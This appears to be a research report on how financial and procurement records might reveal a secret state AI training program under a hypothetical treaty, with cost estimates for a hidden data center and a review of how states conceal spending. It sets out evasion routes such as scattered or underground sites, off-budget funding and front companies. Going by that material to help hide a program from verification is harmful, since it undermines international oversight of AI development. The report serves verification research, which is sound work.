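# Financial and procurement evidence of a secret state AI program

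## What is a secret state AI program, and why look at its money?

A covert AI program is AI training that a state runs in secret and that would break an agreement the state has joined. No treaty in force limits how much computing power a state may use to train an AI system or how large its data centers may be, so covert programs in this sense remain hypothetical. Researchers study them because governments are more likely to accept limits they can check.

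A secret AI program would still have to pay for chips, buildings, power equipment and people. Purchase records and financial intelligence, which is information about payments, accounts and ownership gathered to find hidden activity, might therefore expose a program that satellites miss. Several authors have proposed using such evidence to detect secret AI programs, most of them in only a few lines.

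Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe what the limits might be in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training) and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. That ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.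 Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, still listed verification measures with China among the things Washington should prepare.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a state could break a treaty like this. It could run forbidden training in a data center that inspectors already know about, or it could operate a data center that the treaty does not allow. The second is likely to leave more financial evidence. A state that misuses declared chips has already bought them, housed them and hired people to run them, so the violation adds little to its spending. For a hidden data center, it must secretly buy and house more chips and hire more staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026)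 describes the opponent in this second case as a government that is very good at security, may own secret data centers, and may be running a program whose existence inspectors do not suspect, which Scher compares to a secret Manhattan Project.

### What satellites can and cannot find

National technical means are a state's own methods of monitoring other states without their cooperation, such as satellites and signals interception. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I (1972) to New START (2010) expressly authorize these methods and forbid each side from interfering with the other's. For AI, Wasil and colleagues list five: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Satellites are appealing because a state can use them without anyone's permission, and a large AI data center must release a lot of heat that satellites can detect.

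In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an imagery analyst identifies the cooling towers, chillers, substations and gas turbines around Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis. Estimates of its power based on the cooling equipment range from about 200 to 500 megawatts (MW), against a published figure of 300. These estimates are useful but rough, and the site's location was public; finding an unknown site is harder. Optical imagery shows only the outside of a building, not the chips inside, and the analyst considers it better for tracking construction than for discovering data centers. Even some of the largest may look too generic to identify without a known location.

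Public trackers also rely on other leads. According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI finds data centers through news, satellite images and its own earlier work, then uses permits and company disclosures for the details. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news story, rumor or database. A government that wanted secrecy would have good reason to keep its own sites that obscure.

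*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite detection mostly works for sites above about 10 MW, provided that nobody is concealing anything. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about that much power and needs tall cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants. This equipment looks out of place on a facility that fits in roughly 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site of 100 fits inside a 12-meter container.

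The evidence for the 10 MW line is thin. It comes from one piece of open research, a data center classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Those four drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample has nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the method's real limit could lie anywhere in that gap. An analyst searching a whole country would also need to know how many factories and warehouses the classifier flags by mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study. They take it as proof that detection is possible at 10 MW, and they allow that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

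If a state hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They get a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster by counting chips. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder can be traced too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

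A violation would take far fewer than a million chips. An H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If 10,000 of them sustained 40 percent of that rate, they would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft in about three days, and a thousand would pass it in a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a state that spreads 100,000 H100s over twenty data centers of 5,000 each. Each data center would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each of them if it already had the chips, and they advise inspectors to put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for buildings.

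Other sensors may narrow the gap. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) finds that even a 16-chip site stands out on the electricity grid if it has its own meter, but does not cover power that a state generates off the grid. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think the seabed is a less likely hiding place than underground halls or disguised industrial buildings.

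### The proposal to follow the money

A state can hide an AI program by burying its buildings or scattering them, but it still has to pay for them, and scattering raises the price. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that training across many small sites is less efficient than training in one large one, so the same model needs more chips, and the state must also equip more sites and hire more people to install and maintain them. Hiding the program from satellites in this way therefore creates more purchases and payments. The paper estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost roughly $441 million, and it rates financial and procurement intelligence "very well-suited" to uncovering such a project. This reasoning is sound, but the claim that purchases of this size are easy to detect covers private buyers in market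 economies, not a state buying for itself. The paper also acknowledges that no single tool of this kind would defeat a determined state.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues sketched how the monitoring might work. Governments would require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware and to monitor payments to known makers of AI chips. Analysts would then compare the financial data with customs records, which helps because the two sets of records have different gaps. A large payment to a chip supplier with no matching import would need explaining, as would a shipment that no declared data center seems to have paid for. Customs data alone can also be a warning sign, if a region imports far more chips than its declared facilities could use.

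The model for the banks' part is the suspicious activity report, a bank's confidential report to its government about a transaction it finds suspect. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from the early 2010s in which one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme, several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. The case is weaker evidence that these reports would catch a government, which, unlike a bribery ring, can give orders to the banks on its own territory and to the office that reads their reports. Wasil and colleagues name shell companies (registered companies with little or no activity of their own, which hold assets or pass on payments) as a weakness of financial monitoring, and chips that a country makes at home as a weakness of customs data.

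Scher and Thiergart cover the idea briefly in a long catalog. They reason that AI projects are very expensive, so a covert one might leave a substantial money trail, and agencies could look for purchases of raw materials, chips and other data center components. They rate the measure's feasibility as high and estimate that it would take less than a year to put in place. The rating means that there is no major technical hurdle to starting, given political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. It does not estimate how often the method would detect a covert project. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their ratings, and the only earlier work they cite for this one is the paper by Wasil and colleagues.

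Scher's 2026 catalog adds chip rentals and hiring to the things to look for. Tracking rentals fills a gap, because a program that rents its computing power never appears as a buyer of hardware. Scher, however, lists financial intelligence among the ways to watch organizations and people already under suspicion. For projects that nobody suspects yet, Scher lists human and signals intelligence, as in past searches for secret weapons programs. Scher also warns that AI research looks harder to detect than those programs were, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Financial evidence may be better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. The proposals leave this question open, although the answer makes a large difference to what an agency should expect from them.

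Few others have taken the idea up. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for AI treaties and find that only two, those of Wasil and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart, include financial intelligence, while six include satellite surveillance. This count slightly understates the interest, because related ideas appear under other names. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), one of the six that do not list financial intelligence, suggests that data center suppliers' public statements and private documents could help to reveal hidden sites, which is a use of procurement evidence. But when the Institute for Progress urged US intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep their computing power, it named signals and human intelligence, satellite and infrared imagery, and chip supply-chain accounting, but not payments.

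The broadest version is a forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* (AML stands for anti-money-laundering). It proposes linking company ownership, customs data, building permits, electricity use and job advertisements in one network, so that analysts could see connections between scattered facts. The author calls the idea very raw and took the suggested data sources from a chatbot. A more solid detail is that the author's acquaintances in Ukraine have built a tool on top of the government's procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity.

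None of these works tests the method. At least one small classifier study supports using satellite evidence, but there is no equivalent study for financial evidence. A first test would not be hard to design. Researchers could take data centers whose locations are public and check whether payment and customs records alone would have led to them.

### Who holds the records

Budgets, payroll, purchases, and payments through intermediaries could all provide evidence about a covert program. These sources differ most in who holds the records and whether that holder has to obey the state under suspicion.

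Budgets are the weakest evidence because the suspected state writes its own, and its finance ministry, spending departments and auditors keep the accounts. Outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. They can look for totals that do not add up or large sums with no stated purpose, but some public spending, which economists call extrabudgetary, never passes through the published budget.

Payroll records are nearly as hard for outsiders to see, because the employer, the bank that pays the salaries and the tax office hold them, and all three are normally inside the country. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs such as job advertisements and the visible careers of researchers. It helps that relatively few researchers matter to frontier AI. Scher estimates that they number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

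A purchase is different because the seller keeps records as well as the buyer. A procurement record is any document that a purchase leaves, such as a tender, a contract, an invoice, a customs entry, or a warranty or service agreement. If the goods cross a border, the shipping company and the customs offices on both sides have records too. For advanced AI chips, very few suppliers hold these records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that such chips need, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. A data center also needs ancillary equipment such as transformers, generators, cooling, and network and storage gear. More companies sell this equipment, so investigators would find more records, but each would tell them less because hospitals and factories buy many of the same things. If a state makes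 the equipment itself, both the buyer's and the supplier's records stay inside the country.

Records of payments through intermediaries are the most scattered. A front company has some real or apparent business and buys on behalf of a hidden customer, often through shell companies. Company registers list directors and shareholders, but not always the beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls the company. Each company's bank has its account history. A payment that crosses borders, particularly in dollars, may also pass through a correspondent bank, which carries payments for foreign banks and so sees transactions between foreigners. That bank is often subject to the reporting rules of a government that the suspected state cannot instruct.

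## What would a secret program cost, and what would it buy?

A covert program with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $5 billion to set up and about $115 million a year to run, not counting researchers' pay. AI servers would account for more than two-thirds of the setup cost. These figures are for a single site that draws about 130 megawatts and uses chips of the H100's generation. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site is at the upper end of what a state might be able to hide.

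### The price of computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold its H100 and H200 chips for $22,000 to $30,000 each in 2025, with a midpoint of about $25,600. The chips have to run in servers, and in one parts breakdown that Epoch AI cites, a complete eight-chip server costs 38 percent more than the chips alone. At the midpoint price, that comes to about $35,000 per chip, which roughly matches public price listings. The largest cloud companies pay much less, around $190,000 for an eight-chip server, or $24,000 per chip. A state that buys quietly through intermediaries would be unlikely to get that discount.

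Most buyers in 2026 want newer hardware than the H100, so prices have to be converted to a price per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this unit compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second. By Nvidia's specifications, a chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, counts as about 2.5 H100s when installed in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, so a rack counts as about 180.

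Estimates of what these racks cost vary widely. For the older Blackwell rack, the GB200, Epoch AI collected analysts' figures from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. For its successor, the GB300, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* gives a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $4 million, but an industry source told the site that it costs $6 million to $6.5 million. The gap between the GB300 estimates matters because that rack leads Nvidia's rack shipments this year, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026).

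| System | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server (8 chips) | $190,000–280,000 | 8 | $24,000–35,000 |
| H200 server (8 chips) | $322,500–500,000 | 8 | $40,000–63,000 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | $2.6–3.5 million | about 180 | $14,000–19,000 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | $4–6.5 million | about 180 | $22,000–36,000 |
| VR200 rack (72 chips, volume sales in 2027) | $7.8–9.1 million | about 630 | $12,000–14,000 |
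| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | about $8 million | about 300 | about $27,000 |

The H200 looks like a bad deal here because it performs no more operations than an H100. Buyers pay more for its extra memory, which isn't included in the H100-equivalent measure. The H200 and Huawei prices come from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a back-of-envelope comparison whose results are, by its own account, very sensitive to hardware prices, which sellers rarely disclose.

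A reasonable middle price for a secret buyer is $35,000 per H100-equivalent. This matches the H100 listings and the higher GB300 quote, and is well above what a favored customer pays.

### What the site costs to build

At $35,000 each, 100,000 H100-equivalents cost $3.5 billion. If they are actual H100s, they fill 12,500 servers, which need a network to work on one model together. ChinaTalk budgets eight cables at $420 each and a 0.38 share of a $40,000 switch per server, which comes to $18,560 per server, or about $230 million in total. The research firm Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts storage at 1 to 1.5 percent of capital cost, or about $70 million here.

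ChinaTalk assumes that the building and its power and cooling equipment cost $10 million per MW in the United States and $6 million in China. At the American rate, 130 MW costs $1.3 billion. Bernstein's cost breakdown gives a rough idea of how that money would be spent. Generators and turbines account for 6 percent of a site's total capital cost, transformers 5 percent, backup power supplies 4 percent and cooling 4 percent. On a $5.1 billion site, these four items come to almost $1 billion, which leaves about $330 million of the $1.3 billion for land, the shell of the building and construction workers.

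The total is therefore:

$3.5 billion (servers) + $0.23 billion (network) + $0.07 billion (storage) + $1.3 billion (construction) = $5.1 billion.

Top-down estimates per gigawatt (GW) give similar costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $30 billion per GW of total site power, or $3.9 billion for a 130 MW site. The manufacturer Foxconn expects up to $47 billion per GW for a site full of Nvidia's next generation of racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At that rate, a 130 MW site would cost $6.1 billion. Sites with newer chips would get more computing power from the same 130 MW, so these figures are only a check on the order of magnitude.

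The program would spend most of the $5.1 billion in a few months near the end of construction. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100 MW data center in the United States takes about two years from approval to first operation, and notes that the chips typically arrive at the end. For a year or more before that, an analyst looking for the program's money would see a fairly ordinary construction project. Some power equipment has to be ordered much earlier, since North American buyers now wait more than two years on average for a large transformer.

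### What it costs to run

Electricity is the largest running cost. A site that draws 130 MW continuously for a year uses 1.14 terawatt-hours, which costs about $80 million at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. ChinaTalk's average industrial prices, 6 cents in China and 9 cents in the United States, give a range of $68 million to $102 million. These figures are probably too high, because data centers seldom run at full power. At the 71 percent utilization that Epoch AI assumes in its cost model, the bill at 7 cents falls to $57 million.

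Maintenance and site staff add perhaps $35 million a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the yearly operating cost of a 1 GW data center at $0.9 billion. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that under the model's assumptions about power prices and utilization, which leaves $0.3 billion for maintenance, staff, taxes and water. A 130 MW site has about 114 MW of computing equipment, so its share of the $0.3 billion is about $35 million. The site needs about 160 employees if it is staffed at the same rate as Microsoft's 400 MW data center in Wisconsin, which ChinaTalk uses as its benchmark. They would cost $20 million a year at American pay, or $4 million at Chinese pay.

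Running the site for a year therefore costs around 2 percent of what it cost to build. A program would be hard to find by its running costs, because a state could pay $115 million a year out of many ordinary budgets and would have no reason to send most of that money abroad.

The servers do wear out or fall behind, however. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that operators replace their chips every four years, so a program that lasted would have to make its largest purchase again. To compare the site with companies that rent their computing power, the purchase price can be spread over the equipment's life. Epoch AI does this by charging 24 percent of the price of servers and networks to each year, and 13 percent of the price of buildings, which includes the cost of the money tied up in them. On this basis:

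$3.8 billion × 0.24 + $1.3 billion × 0.13 + $115 million = about $1.2 billion a year.

In Epoch AI's earlier model, a 100 MW site with H100 servers cost $10.8 million a year per MW of computing equipment. At that rate, 114 MW would also cost $1.2 billion a year. For 100,000 chips, that is $1.37 per chip per hour, slightly below the cheapest rental rates.

### What moves the total

A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 650 MW and cost about $25.5 billion to build and $575 million a year to run, if every line grows fivefold. Larger buyers usually get better prices, so these cost estimates may be a little high.

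In a favorable case, the smaller site costs about $3 billion. The state buys 556 GB300 racks at $4 million each, for $2.2 billion. Because the newer chips do more work per watt, the site needs only about 100 MW, which adds $0.6 billion at Chinese construction costs. Network and storage equipment accounts for the rest. The half-million version would cost about $15 billion. China, the state most analysts have in mind, may not be able to combine these chips with its low construction costs, because US export controls have restricted its access to the most advanced chips.

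In an expensive case, the program would cost about $9 billion. The state would pay $450,000 for each H200 server, ChinaTalk's working price, so 12,500 servers would cost $5.6 billion. Construction would cost $24 million per MW, double the $12 million at the top of the American range, because the state would build underground. The doubling is a guess, since the cost of building underground depends on the rock, the depth and whether a suitable tunnel already exists. Five times as many chips would cost about $45 billion.

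Servers make up so much of the cost that hiding the building would add relatively little. Doubling the construction cost of the $5.1 billion site would add $1.3 billion, or about a quarter. Scattering the program could cost a similar amount. If it required 25 percent more chips, the extra servers alone would cost almost $900 million. Buying chips on a gray market could cost more than either. Epoch AI cites reported street prices of $35,000 to $69,000 for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, though it doubts that the top of this range is typical. At $69,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $6.9 billion, not including the rest of the server hardware.

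Newer chips quickly reduce the cost. Nvidia's VR200 rack, which uses its Vera Rubin chips, costs roughly twice as much as a GB300 but performs about 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations. About 160 of these racks would supply 100,000 H100-equivalents. Foxconn fits 3,557 racks into a gigawatt, so 160 would need 45 MW, and at Foxconn's price of $47 billion per GW, the whole site would cost about $2.1 billion. Memory shortages are raising prices for now. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reports that many of Nvidia's servers will go up by more than 15% in early 2027. Over a few years, though, monitoring that looks for purchases above a fixed sum would miss increasingly large programs.

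Including network and storage gear, a site built with domestic chips would cost a little over $4 billion, in the same range as one built with Nvidia chips. About 330 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems would supply 100,000 H100-equivalents for $2.7 billion. They use far more electricity than Nvidia systems, about 0.6 MW each, so the site would need around 230 MW including cooling. At Chinese prices, the larger building would cost $1.4 billion and the electricity $120 million a year. Unlike with Nvidia chips, most of the money would stay inside China, but some would leave traces abroad. ChinaTalk found that Huawei still depended on stockpiled foreign memory chips and that no CloudMatrix system used only Chinese components.

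China's main limit is its supply of chips, which money cannot quickly increase. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect Chinese production of AI chips in 2026 to reach only 1 to 2 percent of the American level. A secret order for 100,000 H100-equivalents would take a noticeable share of China's output from companies that are already short of chips. Their complaints, or unexplained gaps between what factories make and what customers receive, might be easier to spot than the payment.

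### What the program would buy

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the world's leading AI data centers in mid-2024, but the leaders are now much larger. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. If Colossus 2 has the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI forecast for it in 2025, Horinger has about 98,000. A secret program with 100,000 would therefore have roughly the same capacity as Horinger.

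That is still more than enough to break a strict treaty. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would exceed the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty after seven hours. Over three months they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times the ceiling.

Three months of the site's time would cost $300 million, a quarter of its yearly cost, but that covers only the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final runs for released models took 9.6 percent of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. At these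 ratios, a program with a $300 million final run would spend $1.3 billion to $3.1 billion on computing in total, enough to run the site for about 1 to 2.5 years.

A secret program might need fewer experiments than OpenAI did, because it could copy methods that others had already shown to work. Denain and Wu looked for this effect but could not settle the question with only three companies. MiniMax, which was behind the frontier, spent a larger share than OpenAI on final runs, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. A treaty that stopped open research would also leave a violator with less and less to copy. A hidden site is therefore likely to operate for a year or more before it produces anything, which gives investigators time to discover its purchases.

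Researchers are the other large cost. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year. For every dollar of research computing, the two companies spent 34 and 39 cents on staff. These ratios suggest that a site costing $1.2 billion a year would have a payroll of $410 million to $470 million, several times its electricity bill.

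This payroll estimate is uncertain. The two companies are small, their staff costs include people who sell and maintain products, and a government may pay its scientists differently. The breakdown for Anthropic does not separate staff from other expenses. A secret program would avoid one of the companies' main costs, running models for customers. This accounted for an estimated $2.7 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in costs in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion for research computing.

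### How large is this for a company or a state?

The program would be small next to the leading AI companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it spends close to $40 billion a year, more than thirty times the secret site's yearly cost of $1.2 billion. The half-million version, at about $6 billion a year, would cost 15 percent of what Anthropic spends. America's largest technology companies together will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so $5.1 billion is less than 1 percent of the total.

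A smaller company could not explain such a sum. In the latest twelve months that Denain and Wu could examine, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. If a Chinese company of that size suddenly acquired $5 billion of servers, anyone who could see its accounts would want to know who was paying.

Governments can absorb the cost of the $5.1 billion site more easily. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense and a little over $100 billion on intelligence. The site would take about 0.5 percent of one year's defense spending or 5 percent of the intelligence budget, and half those shares each year if the payments were spread over two years. China's official defense budget was about $250 billion in 2025, so the site would take about 2 percent. China publishes no total for intelligence, but it has other large sources of money. Phillips-Robins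 and colleagues count more than $150 billion of state support for its AI supply chain since 2014, plus a further package in 2024 worth up to $47.5 billion.

Spending on a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be harder to overlook. Building it would cost $25.5 billion, about a quarter of annual American intelligence spending and a tenth of China's official defense budget. Either government could find the money, but it would probably have to cut other spending or raise the total.

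The table breaks down the middle estimate. The last column applies to a state with no advanced chip industry of its own. China could spend most of the money in the first three lines domestically, apart from foreign memory and other components.

| Cost line | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 500,000 H100-equivalents | Likely supplier | Does the purchase normally cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-off** | | | | |
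| AI servers | $3.5 billion | $17.5 billion | Nvidia, through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro; Huawei in China | Yes |
| Network | $230 million | $1.2 billion | Nvidia and other makers of switches and cables | Yes |
| Storage | $70 million | $350 million | Makers of memory chips and disk drives | Usually |
| Generators, turbines and backup power | $510 million | $2.6 billion | Large engineering companies such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy | Often |
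| Transformers | $260 million | $1.3 billion | Specialist manufacturers | Often; the United States imports most of its large ones |
| Cooling | $200 million | $1 billion | Makers of chillers and cooling towers | Sometimes |
| Land, building and construction work | $330 million | $1.7 billion | Local owners and builders | Rarely |
| **Total to build** | **$5.1 billion** | **$25.5 billion** | | |
| **Every year** | | | | |
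| Electricity | $80 million | $400 million | The local grid or the site's own plant | Rarely, except for imported fuel |
| Maintenance and other site costs | $15 million | $75 million | Local contractors and equipment makers | Sometimes, for parts and service |
| Site staff | $20 million | $100 million | Local workers | Rarely |
| **Total to run, without researchers** | **$115 million** | **$575 million** | | |
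| Researchers | about $440 million | $440 million to $2.2 billion | Universities, AI companies and state institutes | Sometimes, for recruits from abroad |

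## Can a state hide the spending in its budget?

A large state can hide in its published budget a program built around a $5.1 billion site. Such a program would cost about $1.6 billion a year, including researchers' pay and with the cost of the site spread over its working life. Estimates of China's military spending differ by more than a hundred times that amount, so outsiders who read only the accounts would miss the program. In two well-documented American cases, insiders noticed secret spending, but more from construction sites and new workers than from the accounts.

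### How budgets carry secret money

The simplest way to hide spending is a classified budget line, where the government publishes a total and withholds the detail. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending worldwide, estimates that a "Classified residual" made up about 79 percent of Russia's National Defence budget in 2025, up from 73 percent in 2024. The United States similarly gives a single figure for its Military Intelligence Program, which Newsroom America (2026) reported in October 2026 as $30.9 billion for the fiscal year.

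Governments also put secret spending under misleading budget headings. The CIA judged in *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) that the Soviet budget for "science" probably covered most military and space research. The US Air Force has used much of its budget as cover for secret activities, according to Tim Weiner's reporting, as described by New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

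Extrabudgetary spending does not appear under any heading in the budget. A SIPRI researcher explains in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Global military spending rise continues* that Iran uses off-budget oil revenue to finance its military, including missile and drone production. A state can also buy equipment through companies it owns. A state telephone or power company has ordinary reasons to buy servers and transformers, and it can pay for them from its own revenue or with a loan from a state bank. The purchase then appears in the company's accounts, if it publishes any, and not in the government's.

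Off-budget spending is not suspicious in itself. SIPRI notes that Germany has expanded its off-budget funds to get around its own limits on debt, and these funds are publicly known. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) calculates that 30 percent of China's defense spending falls outside its official defense budget, compared with 31 to 36 percent for the United States. Treating such spending as a sign of cheating would therefore implicate both countries, even though much of the American share is openly budgeted under other departments, including money for the Coast Guard and veterans' health care.

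### Subtracting what is known

The residual method starts with a published total and subtracts every item that analysts can identify. The remainder is an upper limit on hidden spending if the total is accurate and complete. Western specialists used a related method on communist countries during the Cold War. According to a NATO working paper, they started with the official defense budget and then looked for more defense items under other headings.

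The Russian figures show how little a residual can reveal. SIPRI estimates Russia's military spending at $190 billion in 2025, some of which lies outside the National Defence budget. Suppose that the National Defence budget accounted for only half of it, or $95 billion. The classified part would then be:

$95 billion × 0.79 = $75 billion.

A program that cost $1.6 billion a year would take up about 2 percent of this. The increase in the classified share from 73 to 79 percent alone amounts to $5.7 billion, more than the cost of building the site. Russia's war in Ukraine is a much more likely reason for the increase than a hidden data center, but an analyst with only the budget could not tell which was responsible.

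American intelligence totals pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The Federation of American Scientists lists $54.6 billion for the national program and $24 billion for the military one in fiscal year 2011, then $53.9 billion and $21.5 billion in 2012. The combined total fell by $3.2 billion, twice the yearly cost of the AI program, so a new secret project of that size could have started in the same year and the total would still have fallen.

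Some officials have nevertheless worried that totals reveal too much. In February 1996, CIA director John Deutch opposed publishing the budget of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites. He argued that anyone who tracked the NRO's total over several years could estimate how many satellites it launched (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States*, 1996). The committee's chairman, Arlen Specter, asked how likely it was that anyone would work this out, but did not get a figure.

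Deutch's argument is plausible for an agency that buys a few very expensive things. It would also apply to a data center if outsiders could see the yearly budget of the agency that paid for it. Building the $5.1 billion site over two years would add about $2.6 billion a year, or 8 percent, to a budget the size of the Military Intelligence Program's. The same amount would be hard to notice in the entire American defense budget. The residual method therefore needs detailed figures, which a state can stop publishing if it wants to hide the spending.

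### Counting what is visible and pricing it

The building-block method estimates military spending without using the published budget. Analysts count the forces and facilities they can observe, such as missiles, ships and soldiers, estimate the cost of each, and add up the results. NATO (1968) describes this as the usual American method for estimating Soviet military spending. It was useful because the official Soviet figures could be too high as well as too low. The announced defense budget for 1968 was about 15 percent higher than the previous year's, but Western experts thought actual spending had grown only half as fast. The same paper points out that the official figures depended heavily on the image communist leaders wished to present.

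For the CIA, the hard part was the prices. It wanted to know how heavy a burden defense was for the Soviet economy, which meant expressing the cost in rubles:

burden = (number of items × price of each in rubles) ÷ gross national product.

Satellite images could help analysts count items but could not show their prices. If the analysts counted every tank correctly but assumed half the true price, their estimate of the tanks' total cost would also be half the true figure.

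CIA studies up to the mid-1970s put Soviet defense spending at 6 to 8 percent of gross national product. In a 1975 memo, the Department of Defense called these analyses unconvincing and argued that 10 to 20 percent was much more likely, while admitting considerable uncertainty. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate to 11 to 13 percent. Its later report, *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles*, gives 11 to 12 percent or 12 to 13 percent for 1970 to 1976, depending on what counts as defense.

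The CIA told Congress that its main error was to overestimate how efficiently Soviet factories made weapons. A less efficient factory uses more labor and materials for each tank, so the estimate of Soviet spending rose even though the CIA had not discovered a much larger army. The correction was largest for weapons and other military investment, where the new figures were about four times the old ones.

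Analysts also revised their estimates of trends long after the event. In the mid-1980s, the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency agreed that growth in Soviet military spending had begun to slow in 1974, not in 1976 as they had believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. American analysts had watched the Soviet Union more closely than any other country, yet they took about a decade to correctly date a change in its whole military budget.

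Prices would be less of a problem with AI, because chips have market prices. Even the wide range of quotes for Nvidia's racks leaves less room for error than the Soviet figures did. Counting the hardware is the problem, because analysts can price only what they have found. A building-block estimate leaves out any data center that satellites have missed, so it cannot reveal a hidden one. The method is useful for estimating what a known site cost, or when investigators can count chips at the factory instead of in the data center.

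In principle, analysts could combine the two methods by taking an estimate of everything a state spends on its military and subtracting the cost of everything they can see. The gap would contain the hidden programs, but it would also contain the errors in both estimates. Take a country that spends $336 billion, as SIPRI estimates for China, nearly all of it on things analysts can see. If each estimate is typically off by just 1 percent, or $3.4 billion, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the gap is:

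√(3.4² + 3.4²) = $4.8 billion.

A 1 percent error in an estimate of the state's spending would be three times the yearly cost of the AI program. No one has come near to estimating a secretive state's spending that accurately. Before 1976, the CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending were off by nearly 50 percent.

### Would the program stand out in China's figures?

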